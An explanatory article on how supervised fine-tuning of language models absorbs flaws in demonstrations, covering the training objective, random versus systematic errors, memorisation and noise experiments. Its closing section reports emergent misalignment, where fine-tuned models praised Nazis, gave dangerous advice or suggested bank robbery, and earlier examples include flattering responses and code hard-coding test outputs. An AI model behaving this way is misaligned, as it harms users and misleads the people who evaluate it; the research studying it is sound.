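# Supervised fine-tuning on low-quality demonstrations: how it fails and which methods resist bad data

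## Demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning and the kinds of bad data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, by training it further on a chosen set of examples. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a prompt with one response, and training makes the model more likely to give that response to that prompt. Developers use SFT to teach a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, call software tools or refuse harmful requests.

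Supervised fine-tuning can pass flaws in the demonstrations on to the model, because it makes flawed responses more likely along with good ones. The common remedy is to filter the data before training. Researchers have also tried giving suspect examples less influence, relabelling them, and replacing the training objective. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early case for replacing the objective. They inferred a reward from the demonstrations, trained the model on it, and described the resulting algorithms as robust to low-quality data.

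### How a model assigns a probability to a response

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments of words. "Learning" can be a single token, though Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that a tokenizer more often splits it into "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the response. Once one token is in place, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the second, and so on until it produces a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole response y, made of m tokens, is the product of these steps:

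$$\pi(y\mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,y_{<j};\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y_{<j} for the tokens already written. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the United States and the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.9, the comma after it 0.95, and "DC" 0.99. Multiplying these gives the response "Washington, DC" a probability of about 0.85. Researchers call the model, seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt, a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

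### Who writes demonstrations

The training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, began with answers written by paid annotators, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Handwritten answers are slow to collect, and very hard to collect at scale for long tasks with many steps. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, describes two substitutes. A developer can train a weaker model on a powerful model's correct solutions, or train a model repeatedly on data it produced itself.

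Synthetic data is also much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of a human-annotated preference example at about 1.30 US dollars and that of a machine-made one at one to two cents. They used the better response in each example as a demonstration for SFT. At every budget where they compared the two sources, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. In most cases, though, spending more than a few hundred dollars on synthetic data brought no further improvement. They suspect that the quality of the synthetic examples limited the gains, since a single small model had generated all of them.

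The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a production pipeline for a model from the company Reflection. Its demonstrations were sampled from earlier versions of the same model and from an open-weight model, or taken from public datasets. For open-ended conversation, the opening prompts came from real users through a collection called WildChat, and models wrote the rest of each dialogue, including the simulated user's turns. Handwritten responses appear in the portion that teaches the model its own identity, which makes up 0.48% of the examples in its set.

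### The SFT objective

Pretraining comes first and uses far more text than anything after it; Zeng and colleagues give more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. SFT usually comes next. With a dataset D of demonstrations, it looks for the parameters that make the demonstrated responses most probable on average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

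The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum with one term for each token of each response, and none of these terms measures the response's quality.

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, a technique much older than language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving system whose designers had it mimic a human driver because they could not easily write down a reward for good driving. A behaviour-cloning dataset records situations and the action the demonstrator took in each, and the learner is trained to predict the action from the situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

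An equivalent way of writing the objective uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If p splits its probability evenly between two responses and q splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 in one order and 0.37 in the other. Maximising the SFT objective amounts to minimising the divergence from π^E to π, where π^E is the "expert policy", meaning whatever process wrote the demonstrations, whether or not it is expert. If the annotators bluff on a fifth of the hard questions, a model that fits π^E perfectly will produce bluffed answers at the same rate.

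### Preference training and its reward

After SFT, most developers train the model on judgements of its outputs. Sun and van der Schaar observe that people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one. The preferred response can also be better than any in the demonstrations. Each training example is a triple of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

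To turn such choices into a score, developers train a reward model r(x, y), a function that rates a response to a prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l as

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

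When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the judge is equally likely to pick either. If one response scores a point higher, the model predicts that the judge will pick it 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in score, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change them.

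The developer then trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy that is usually the model as SFT left it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The constant β sets the price of drifting. The policy stands first in this divergence, whereas it stands second in the one that SFT minimises. For a fixed reward the best policy has an exact form:

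$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the worse when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses this relation between scores and probabilities to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

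Current pipelines vary in what follows SFT. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go from SFT to DPO and then to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Reflection kept Beam's SFT phase short, mainly to establish response formats and tool-call syntax, and relied on reinforcement learning for most of the rest.

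Later reinforcement learning does not automatically remove flaws learned from bad demonstrations. Reflection's researchers modelled how often a behaviour appears as reinforcement learning proceeds. In their equation, rewarded behaviours become more common, penalised ones become rarer, and those that don't affect the reward stay at roughly the frequency they had after SFT. A flaw that the reward model cannot detect would therefore persist.

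### Four kinds of low-quality demonstration

A demonstration is low-quality when its response is flawed. Mistakes in the prompt are a separate problem, because the SFT objective trains the model to reproduce the response y given the prompt x, not x itself. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests incorrect target outputs separately from typing and grammar errors in the inputs.

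The most obvious kind of bad demonstration has wrong content, such as a response that says water boils at 90 degrees Celsius at sea level. This kind also includes invented sources, code that does not run and confident guesses. Reflection's team reviewed responses to time-sensitive questions and removed those in which the model had guessed instead of saying that it did not know or lacked the necessary tool.

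Other responses are acceptable but mediocre. For example, an annotator asked to explain to a seven-year-old why the sky is blue might write "Because of Rayleigh scattering." This kind of response is hard to filter because it passes a check against a reference answer, even though it is useless to the child. Beam's filters targeted some mediocre responses, such as transcripts in which the model pasted in raw tool output or repeated the same call for no reason.

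A response may also be competent and still show a harmful or unwanted trait. For example, a user asks about a plan to open a café with no money set aside for rent, and a fluent, warm response calls the plan brilliant. Or a programming task comes with three tests, and the submitted code hard-codes the three expected outputs. Both examples teach the model bad behavior, but a grader who checks only fluency, or only whether the tests pass, will rate them highly.

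The last kind of bad data comes from annotators of unequal skill, and it is a property of the dataset more than of any single response. For example, a legal translator and someone with two years of evening classes might both translate clauses from German contracts, and the file would store their work in the same format with nothing to tell it apart. *REALM* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning from noisy annotations, points out that behaviour cloning treats all demonstrators as equally expert. Quality can also differ greatly between whole collections. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences did substantially worse than another, and that removing duplicates and restricting the subject matter did not close the gap.

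These kinds overlap. The weaker translator will produce some clauses that are wrong and many that are mediocre.

### Random and systematic error

Errors in all four kinds of bad data can be random or systematic, and this distinction is more useful than the four kinds for predicting damage. Random errors vary from example to example with no pattern, while systematic errors recur predictably, so a model can learn them as a rule.

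Suppose 100 of the 1,000 addition problems in a dataset have wrong answers. If the errors are random slips, the wrong answers vary and occur on all sorts of problems. A model that fits the data closely will give the right answer most of the probability and spread the rest over many wrong ones, so its most likely answer is still correct. Now suppose the 100 wrong answers are on exactly the problems that require carrying a one, and the annotator forgot to carry each time, writing 122 for 47 + 85. The error rate is still 10%, but the prompt now determines both whether the answer is wrong and what the wrong answer is, and every carrying problem the model has seen has a wrong answer.

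The distinction between random and systematic error comes from measurement theory. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, says that random error makes measurements less reliable, while systematic error threatens their validity and can mislead even in large samples. Collecting more data of the same sort therefore helps with random error but not with systematic error.

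Experiments on neural networks show the same divide. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares strong models trained on several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The errors in one set came from a weaker model. In the other sets, the researchers flipped labels at random, or flipped those of the longest or the shortest prompts. Results varied widely across the sets. With random flips, the student model often kept improving throughout training and did not reproduce the errors, whereas with the weaker model's labels it often improved for a while and then began to learn that model's mistakes. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a similar pattern when a model trained on its own answers to problems with increasingly long numbers. The model's own errors did more harm than random wrong answers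 in data of similar accuracy. This is a concern for anyone who relies on model-written demonstrations, because a model's errors tend to be systematic.

Whether an error is learnable also depends on the learner. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for linear models with squared loss that a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theorem does not carry over directly to fine-tuning a large language model, which is not linear, but it suggests that a larger model may be able to learn a pattern that is too intricate for a small one.

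Real annotation errors are seldom purely random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces them to ambiguous items, consistent tendencies of particular annotators, and an annotator's intermittent lapses, and only the last looks much like random noise. Experimenters often inject random errors because they are easy to make, but this can make a model look more robust than it is. The literature review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, held up well under artificial label noise but degraded substantially under realistic noise that depended on the example.

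### What a method can do with a suspect demonstration

Write the SFT objective as a weighted sum over the demonstrations in the dataset:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i} w_i\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i;\theta)$$

Ordinary SFT sets every weight w_i to 1. Methods that resist bad data lower the weight of a suspect demonstration or set it to zero, which is filtering. Some methods weight individual tokens, so they can down-weight one bad sentence and keep the rest of the response. All of these methods need a way to identify which examples or tokens are likely to be bad.

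Reinterpretation changes the prompt x_i but keeps the response at full weight. The response that praised the doomed café stays in the dataset, but its prompt now asks for flattery, which makes it a good demonstration of a different task. The developer leaves out the request for flattery when deploying the model.

The remaining option is to change the training objective so that the model no longer directly maximises the probability of the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains the model to maximise that reward. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains the model to prefer the demonstrations to its own earlier outputs. Both methods still treat all the demonstrations, including flawed ones, as the standard of good behaviour.

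## How likelihood training copies errors in demonstrations

Developers can reduce the damage from flawed demonstrations by choosing more carefully among the model's possible outputs, or by stopping training early. Both remedies work much better against random errors than against systematic ones.

### The optimum is the data distribution

To see why maximising the SFT objective minimises the KL divergence, split the objective for a single prompt x into two parts:

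$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^E}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-H(\pi^E)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^E\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(π^E) is the entropy of the demonstrations, a measure of how varied they are. It depends only on the demonstrators, so training can shrink only the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model gives every response the same probability as the demonstrators do.

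Suppose that 80 of the 100 demonstrations for a prompt give the same good response, and the other 20 give the same bad one. If the model gives the good response with probability q and the bad one otherwise, the objective is

$$0.8\log q+0.2\log(1-q)$$

Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a prompt contain one good response and 20% contain one bad response. If a model gives the good response with probability q and the bad one otherwise, its average log-likelihood is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q). The derivative, 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.8, so users who sample from the optimal model get the bad response 20% of the time. A model that gives the good response 99% of the time scores −0.93, which is lower than both the optimal model's −0.50 and the −0.69 of a model that picks either response with equal probability.

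The same reasoning applies to a mixed group of demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider demonstrators who all answer the same range of prompts, and a learner that has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. The optimal model's output distribution is then the average of the demonstrators' distributions. Its expected quality is the average of theirs, so sampling from it cannot beat the best demonstrator.

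Most prompts in real datasets appear only once. If the only demonstration for a prompt is bad, the model maximises likelihood by giving that bad response every time. The 80/20 result still holds when the model treats similar prompts alike, for example by handling a hundred differently worded requests for a refund letter as one kind of request. Longer training can push the model away from this and towards memorising each response.

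### Choosing the likeliest response

Developers can make the model favor its most likely outputs more strongly by lowering the sampling temperature, τ. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If we treat the 80/20 example as a single choice between two responses, the bad one appears 20% of the time at temperature 1, 6% at 0.5, 0.4% at 0.25 and never at 0.

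Sharpening makes a flaw more frequent when most demonstrations for similar prompts share it. If 70% of the responses to business plans flatter the user, the model flatters 70% of the time at temperature 1, 84% at 0.5 and always at 0. This can happen even when the flaw is uncommon in the dataset as a whole. In the earlier addition example, only 10% of the answers were wrong, but the most likely answer to a new problem that requires carrying would follow the annotator's faulty rule.

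Zhang and colleagues tested the benefit of low temperature in chess. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict moves in human games, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, so the model avoids blunders that only a few of them would make. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its less diverse data.

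A model that always chooses the likeliest token can answer correctly even when most demonstrations are wrong, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on text by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the likeliest token. The false beliefs were spread over so many alternatives that the correct answer was usually the most common. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. The simulated experts' errors were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues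 note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and choosing the likeliest token does not remove those.

A rare bad response can still be the most likely one if its wording never varies and the good responses all differ. Suppose 1% of the responses to "write a poem about autumn" are the same one-line refusal and the other 99% are all different poems. The refusal is then the most likely response. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the most likely complete responses of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, to 1,000 prompts. For 16% of the prompts, the most likely response was empty, and for another 46 prompts it was a placeholder meaning "no output". The prompts with empty responses were generally open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers. Most systems pick one token at a time instead of searching for the most likely whole response.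 They would usually avoid the refusal in the poem example, because few responses begin with its first word.

### Why implausible tokens pull hardest

To choose a token, the model first computes a score z_i, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Maximising the probability of the demonstrated token y is the same as minimising the loss −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σ_k e^{z_k}. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

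$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq y)$$

Gradient descent raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives that token, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Beyond Log Likelihood* as a special case of a formula for a wider family of losses.

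When the model gives a wrong token in a demonstration a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.99, about ten times the 0.1 for a familiar token with a probability of 0.9.

The gap is wider for facts that the model knows well. Suppose it completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" at a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" at 0.01. For a demonstration that says "Sydney", the gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.99 on the "Sydney" logit and -0.95 on the "Canberra" logit. For a correct demonstration, the gradient on the "Canberra" logit is 0.05. The actual change in the logits also depends on how the model's parameters affect them, and because different prompts share parameters, training on one answer can alter others.

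This imbalance drives the model to the 80/20 solution. If the two responses were single tokens, the good demonstrations would push the good token up with a total force of 0.8(1 − q), and the bad ones would push it down with a force of 0.2q. These forces balance at q = 0.8. If the model reached q = 0.99, the bad fifth of the data would push about 25 times as hard as the good four-fifths, and q would fall back toward 0.8.

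A token with low probability may still be correct, however, and may be what the developer wants to teach. On puzzles in which a model must read words drawn in text characters, Li, Qiu and colleagues found that the correct tokens had an average probability of about 0.01 before fine-tuning. The average on mathematics data was 0.81 for one maths-trained model. Losses that change the 1 − p weight must therefore avoid suppressing new material along with mistakes.

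Wrong tokens can also be plausible to the model. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Google Gemma model on solutions to mathematics problems. Its loss at the start of training was 0.86 on correct solutions by humans but 0.59 on completely flawed solutions by a larger Gemma model, because the flawed solutions were closer to what the small model would have written itself. Such errors produce smaller gradients on each token, but they start from a higher probability, so the model needs to change less to reproduce them.

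### How errors add up over a response

A model has more chances to make an error in a longer response. If each step has an independent 5% chance of an error, about 40% of ten-step responses (1 − 0.95^10) and 92% of 50-step responses contain at least one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect response falls to s after about

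$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect response drops below half at step 14, and at 99% it does so at step 69. A small rise in a model's error rate, such as one caused by bad demonstrations, can therefore greatly shorten the tasks it can finish.

The calculation assumes that an early mistake leaves the accuracy of later steps unchanged. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers planted mistakes in the record of each model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The researchers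 suggest that models learn to predict what usually follows a given text, and that a record full of errors makes further errors more likely.

Ordinary SFT does not train a model to recover from its own mistakes. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens (teacher forcing), but in use it predicts from its own. If it makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it must continue from text that may be unlike anything in the demonstrations. Researchers found the same problem in robotics, where a self-driving car that drifts slightly towards the verge encounters views that its human demonstrator seldom saw. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a learner's actions determine what it observes next, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that training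 and test examples come from the same distribution. Li and colleagues gave this mismatch as one reason to replace SFT with inverse reinforcement learning.

If an annotator makes an arithmetic error in step two and bases the rest of the answer on it, SFT trains the model to continue confidently from a mistake, which can be worse than not showing it how to recover. A 2024 study by Alex Havrilla and Maia Iyer, cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that language models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but were very sensitive to errors that corrupted every later step.

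*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that imitation need not make errors snowball, and that the snowballing seen in practice may come from imperfect data, architectures or optimisation rather than from next-token prediction itself. If a model matched the demonstrators' distribution exactly, its partial responses would have the same distribution as theirs, so it would make errors exactly as often as they do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the demonstrators' behaviour exactly. It finds that they can avoid snowballing in principle, but that there is a limit to how much any computationally efficient algorithm can improve on next-token prediction. Real models never match their data perfectly, so they are likely to make some errors beyond those they copy from the demonstrators.

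### Patterns first, noise later

Neural networks tend to fit patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on datasets after replacing 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they learned the wrong ones. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) suggests that this happens because examples of a shared pattern push the parameters in the same direction, while randomly mislabelled examples push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out.

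The balance shifts toward the wrong tokens once the model has learned the correct pattern. Suppose 95% of the tokens are correct and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, while the other 5% are wrong and each get a probability of 0.01. By the 1 − p rule, the wrong tokens supply 84% of the total pull. Further passes through the data (epochs) then mostly train the model to reproduce the errors.

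Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a plateau between the two stages. They fine-tuned BERT to pick out names of people, places and organisations after shuffling some of the training labels. Performance rose quickly, levelled off for several epochs, and then fell as the model memorised the noise. During the plateau, 30% label noise lowered performance on held-out data by only 0.9%, though more noise made the plateau shorter. A version of BERT without pretraining showed no plateau, so pretraining seems to provide much of the protection.

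In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit addition problems, 5% of them with random wrong answers. By about step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers in its training data. By the end it had memorised nearly all of these wrong answers, yet it still solved new problems almost perfectly. Memorising a small amount of random noise can therefore be fairly harmless, at least in a task with a clear rule.

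The order is not universal. Du and colleagues point out that some networks memorise their training set long before they learn the general rule. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and found that the networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones from the start. They computed each update from the whole dataset, and suggest that in this setting a wrong label can produce a stronger training signal than a correct one. Fine-tuning usually computes each update from a small batch, so their result shows that the order can reverse but is less useful for predicting what happens in SFT.

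Early stopping uses this order by ending training when the loss on held-out examples is lowest. It is a weak defence even against memorisation. *TRAP* (2026), which studies how fine-tuned language models memorise private details, reports that memorisation keeps rising until training has run for about ten times as many epochs as early stopping would allow. Early stopping prevents much of this memorisation, but not all. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) also finds high rates of word-for-word memorisation before the best stopping point. Both papers measure how much training text the model retains, not whether that text is wrong, but a model that memorises its demonstrations will memorise the bad ones too.

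Systematic errors are a bigger problem for early stopping, because the model can learn them as patterns while it learns the correct behaviour. If the held-out examples come from the same flawed collection, the held-out loss will fall as the model learns the flaw. A clean held-out set would reveal the problem, but the model may never reach a point in training where it has learned the task but not the flaw.

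Stopping early can also discard good data, because a rare but correct kind of response looks much like noise at first. In one experiment by Tänzer and colleagues, BERT needed at least 25 sentences containing a category of name before it began to recognise it, and about 100 before its performance levelled off.

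## How much damage bad demonstrations do in experiments

Researchers measure the damage from bad demonstrations by corrupting a known share of a dataset, fine-tuning the same model on the clean and corrupted versions, and comparing the results. The effects range from almost no change to a chatbot recommending bank robbery, and the share of bad examples explains only part of this variation.

### Wrong labels and typing errors

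*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports experiments on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to decide whether a review is positive or negative, to find the answer to a question in a passage, and to translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on clean examples.

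In some datasets, the researchers replaced the response. They labeled positive reviews "negative", paired questions with answers taken from elsewhere in the dataset, and paired English sentences with unrelated French ones. In other datasets, they left the responses correct but put typing errors into about 10% of the words in each affected prompt, or grammatical errors into about 15%.

Wrong responses did far more harm than flawed prompts. Qwen2 classified 94.4% of reviews correctly after fine-tuning on clean data. Its accuracy was 90.7% with 20% of the labels flipped, 81.6% with 30% and 57.7% with 40%. It had scored 70% before any fine-tuning, so training with 40% of the labels flipped made it less accurate. With typing errors in 40% of the prompts, it still scored 94.2%.

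The fall to 57.7% is surprising because 60% of the labels were still correct and the models always chose the most likely token. A model that had learned the true proportions would have picked the right label nearly every time. With only two labels, however, every error adds to the same wrong answer, and a small misjudgement about a particular review can overturn a 60 to 40 majority. In translation, the wrong responses were spread across thousands of unrelated sentences. When 40% of the responses were wrong, the two larger models lost less than 5% of their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Question answering fits this explanation less well, because its wrong answers also varied, yet Qwen2's score fell from 68 to 50.

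More corruption did not always mean a worse score. Llama-2 classified 91.6% of reviews correctly with 20% of the labels flipped, 95.1% with 30% and 85.1% with 40%. Its question-answering score was 85.7 on clean data and 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9 at the same three levels of corruption. Chance probably explains much of this. When the researchers repeated the 40% review experiment with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A single run at this level of noise is very weak evidence, and most of the study's results come from single runs.

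The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. GPT-2 scored 82.3% when the researchers flipped 40% of its training labels at random, but 75.5% when they chose examples with a large influence on training. The study's main results use the lower figure, so they may reflect errors more harmful than random mistakes.

### Wrong advice in four fields

Most demonstrations for a chatbot are whole paragraphs, unlike a flipped label, which is a one-word response. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. They set the share of correct responses at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in code, where all the errors were obvious.

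The two kinds of error led to different kinds of bad advice. A model trained on mostly obvious errors generated the claim that insurers never pay for fire damage, while one trained on mostly subtle errors generated the outdated rule that US patents go to whoever invented something first.

The researchers asked each model 100 questions in the relevant field, and another language model graded the answers on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. The table shows how many answers were poor or dangerous after training on data with obvious errors.

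| Correct share of training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 25% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about these results. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the field, and they extend the warning to safety in the conclusion. But they call the effect of the same share insignificant in the results section. The counts of bad answers support the results section. With 10% incorrect data, the code model gave three poor or dangerous answers, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave four.

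Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o earned the top grade on 89 finance questions and 78 law questions. After training on data that was 90% correct, it earned the top grade on 16 finance questions and 9 law questions. This drop seems to support the abstract, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the bad responses from the effect of fine-tuning itself, because the researchers never fine-tuned a model on fully correct data. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

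The finance results suggest that fine-tuning itself was the main cause of the low grades. The model gave 17 excellent answers when half its training data was wrong, 14 when a quarter was wrong and 16 when a tenth was wrong. If the wrong responses had been the main cause, removing most of them should have raised the grades. The correct responses may have been plainer than what GPT-4o writes by default, which would make them mediocre demonstrations for this model.

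Subtle errors appeared to do less damage than obvious ones. When 75% of the law responses were subtly wrong, the model gave 10 poor or dangerous answers, compared with 41 when they were obviously wrong. The grading could partly explain this difference, since a grader is also more likely to miss subtle errors in the model's answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Bad demonstrations can also change how a model behaves on subjects the demonstrations never mention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

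Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on ordinary bad advice also makes models misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, education and car maintenance, and then write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They counted a model's answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced misaligned models in every field, and the subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment.

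The researchers then mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With insecure code, they appeared only at 75%, and the effect was mild. Wang and colleagues caution that these figures are not lower bounds, because earlier researchers studying data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

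Ouyang and colleagues put similar questions to their own models and found a higher threshold for harmful answers. With 90% of the training responses wrong, between 22% and 47% of the finance and law models' answers were harmful, but none were once half the data was correct. However, they generated every answer at temperature 0, so they would have missed harmful answers that appear in only a minority of samples. Their health table repeats the finance numbers, so it adds no evidence about the threshold.

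#### An explanation from personas

Wang and colleagues suggest that the harm spreads because the model learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give terrible advice as a joke. Fine-tuning on bad advice reinforces whatever makes that advice more probable, including writing in the voice of such a character. The character would also behave badly on other subjects, so the model's answers get worse there too.

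To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on data that was only 5% bad also made the component more active, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, so bad examples can affect a model without changing its score on that test.

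#### Which data causes it

The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models from three families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same fields almost never gave such answers.

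Models wrote all these datasets on request, and flawed text written by people seems to have a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and on vulnerable code from real projects. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but only once their output had become generally incoherent. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The persona explanation may account for this, since an algebra mistake is weak evidence that its author is malicious.

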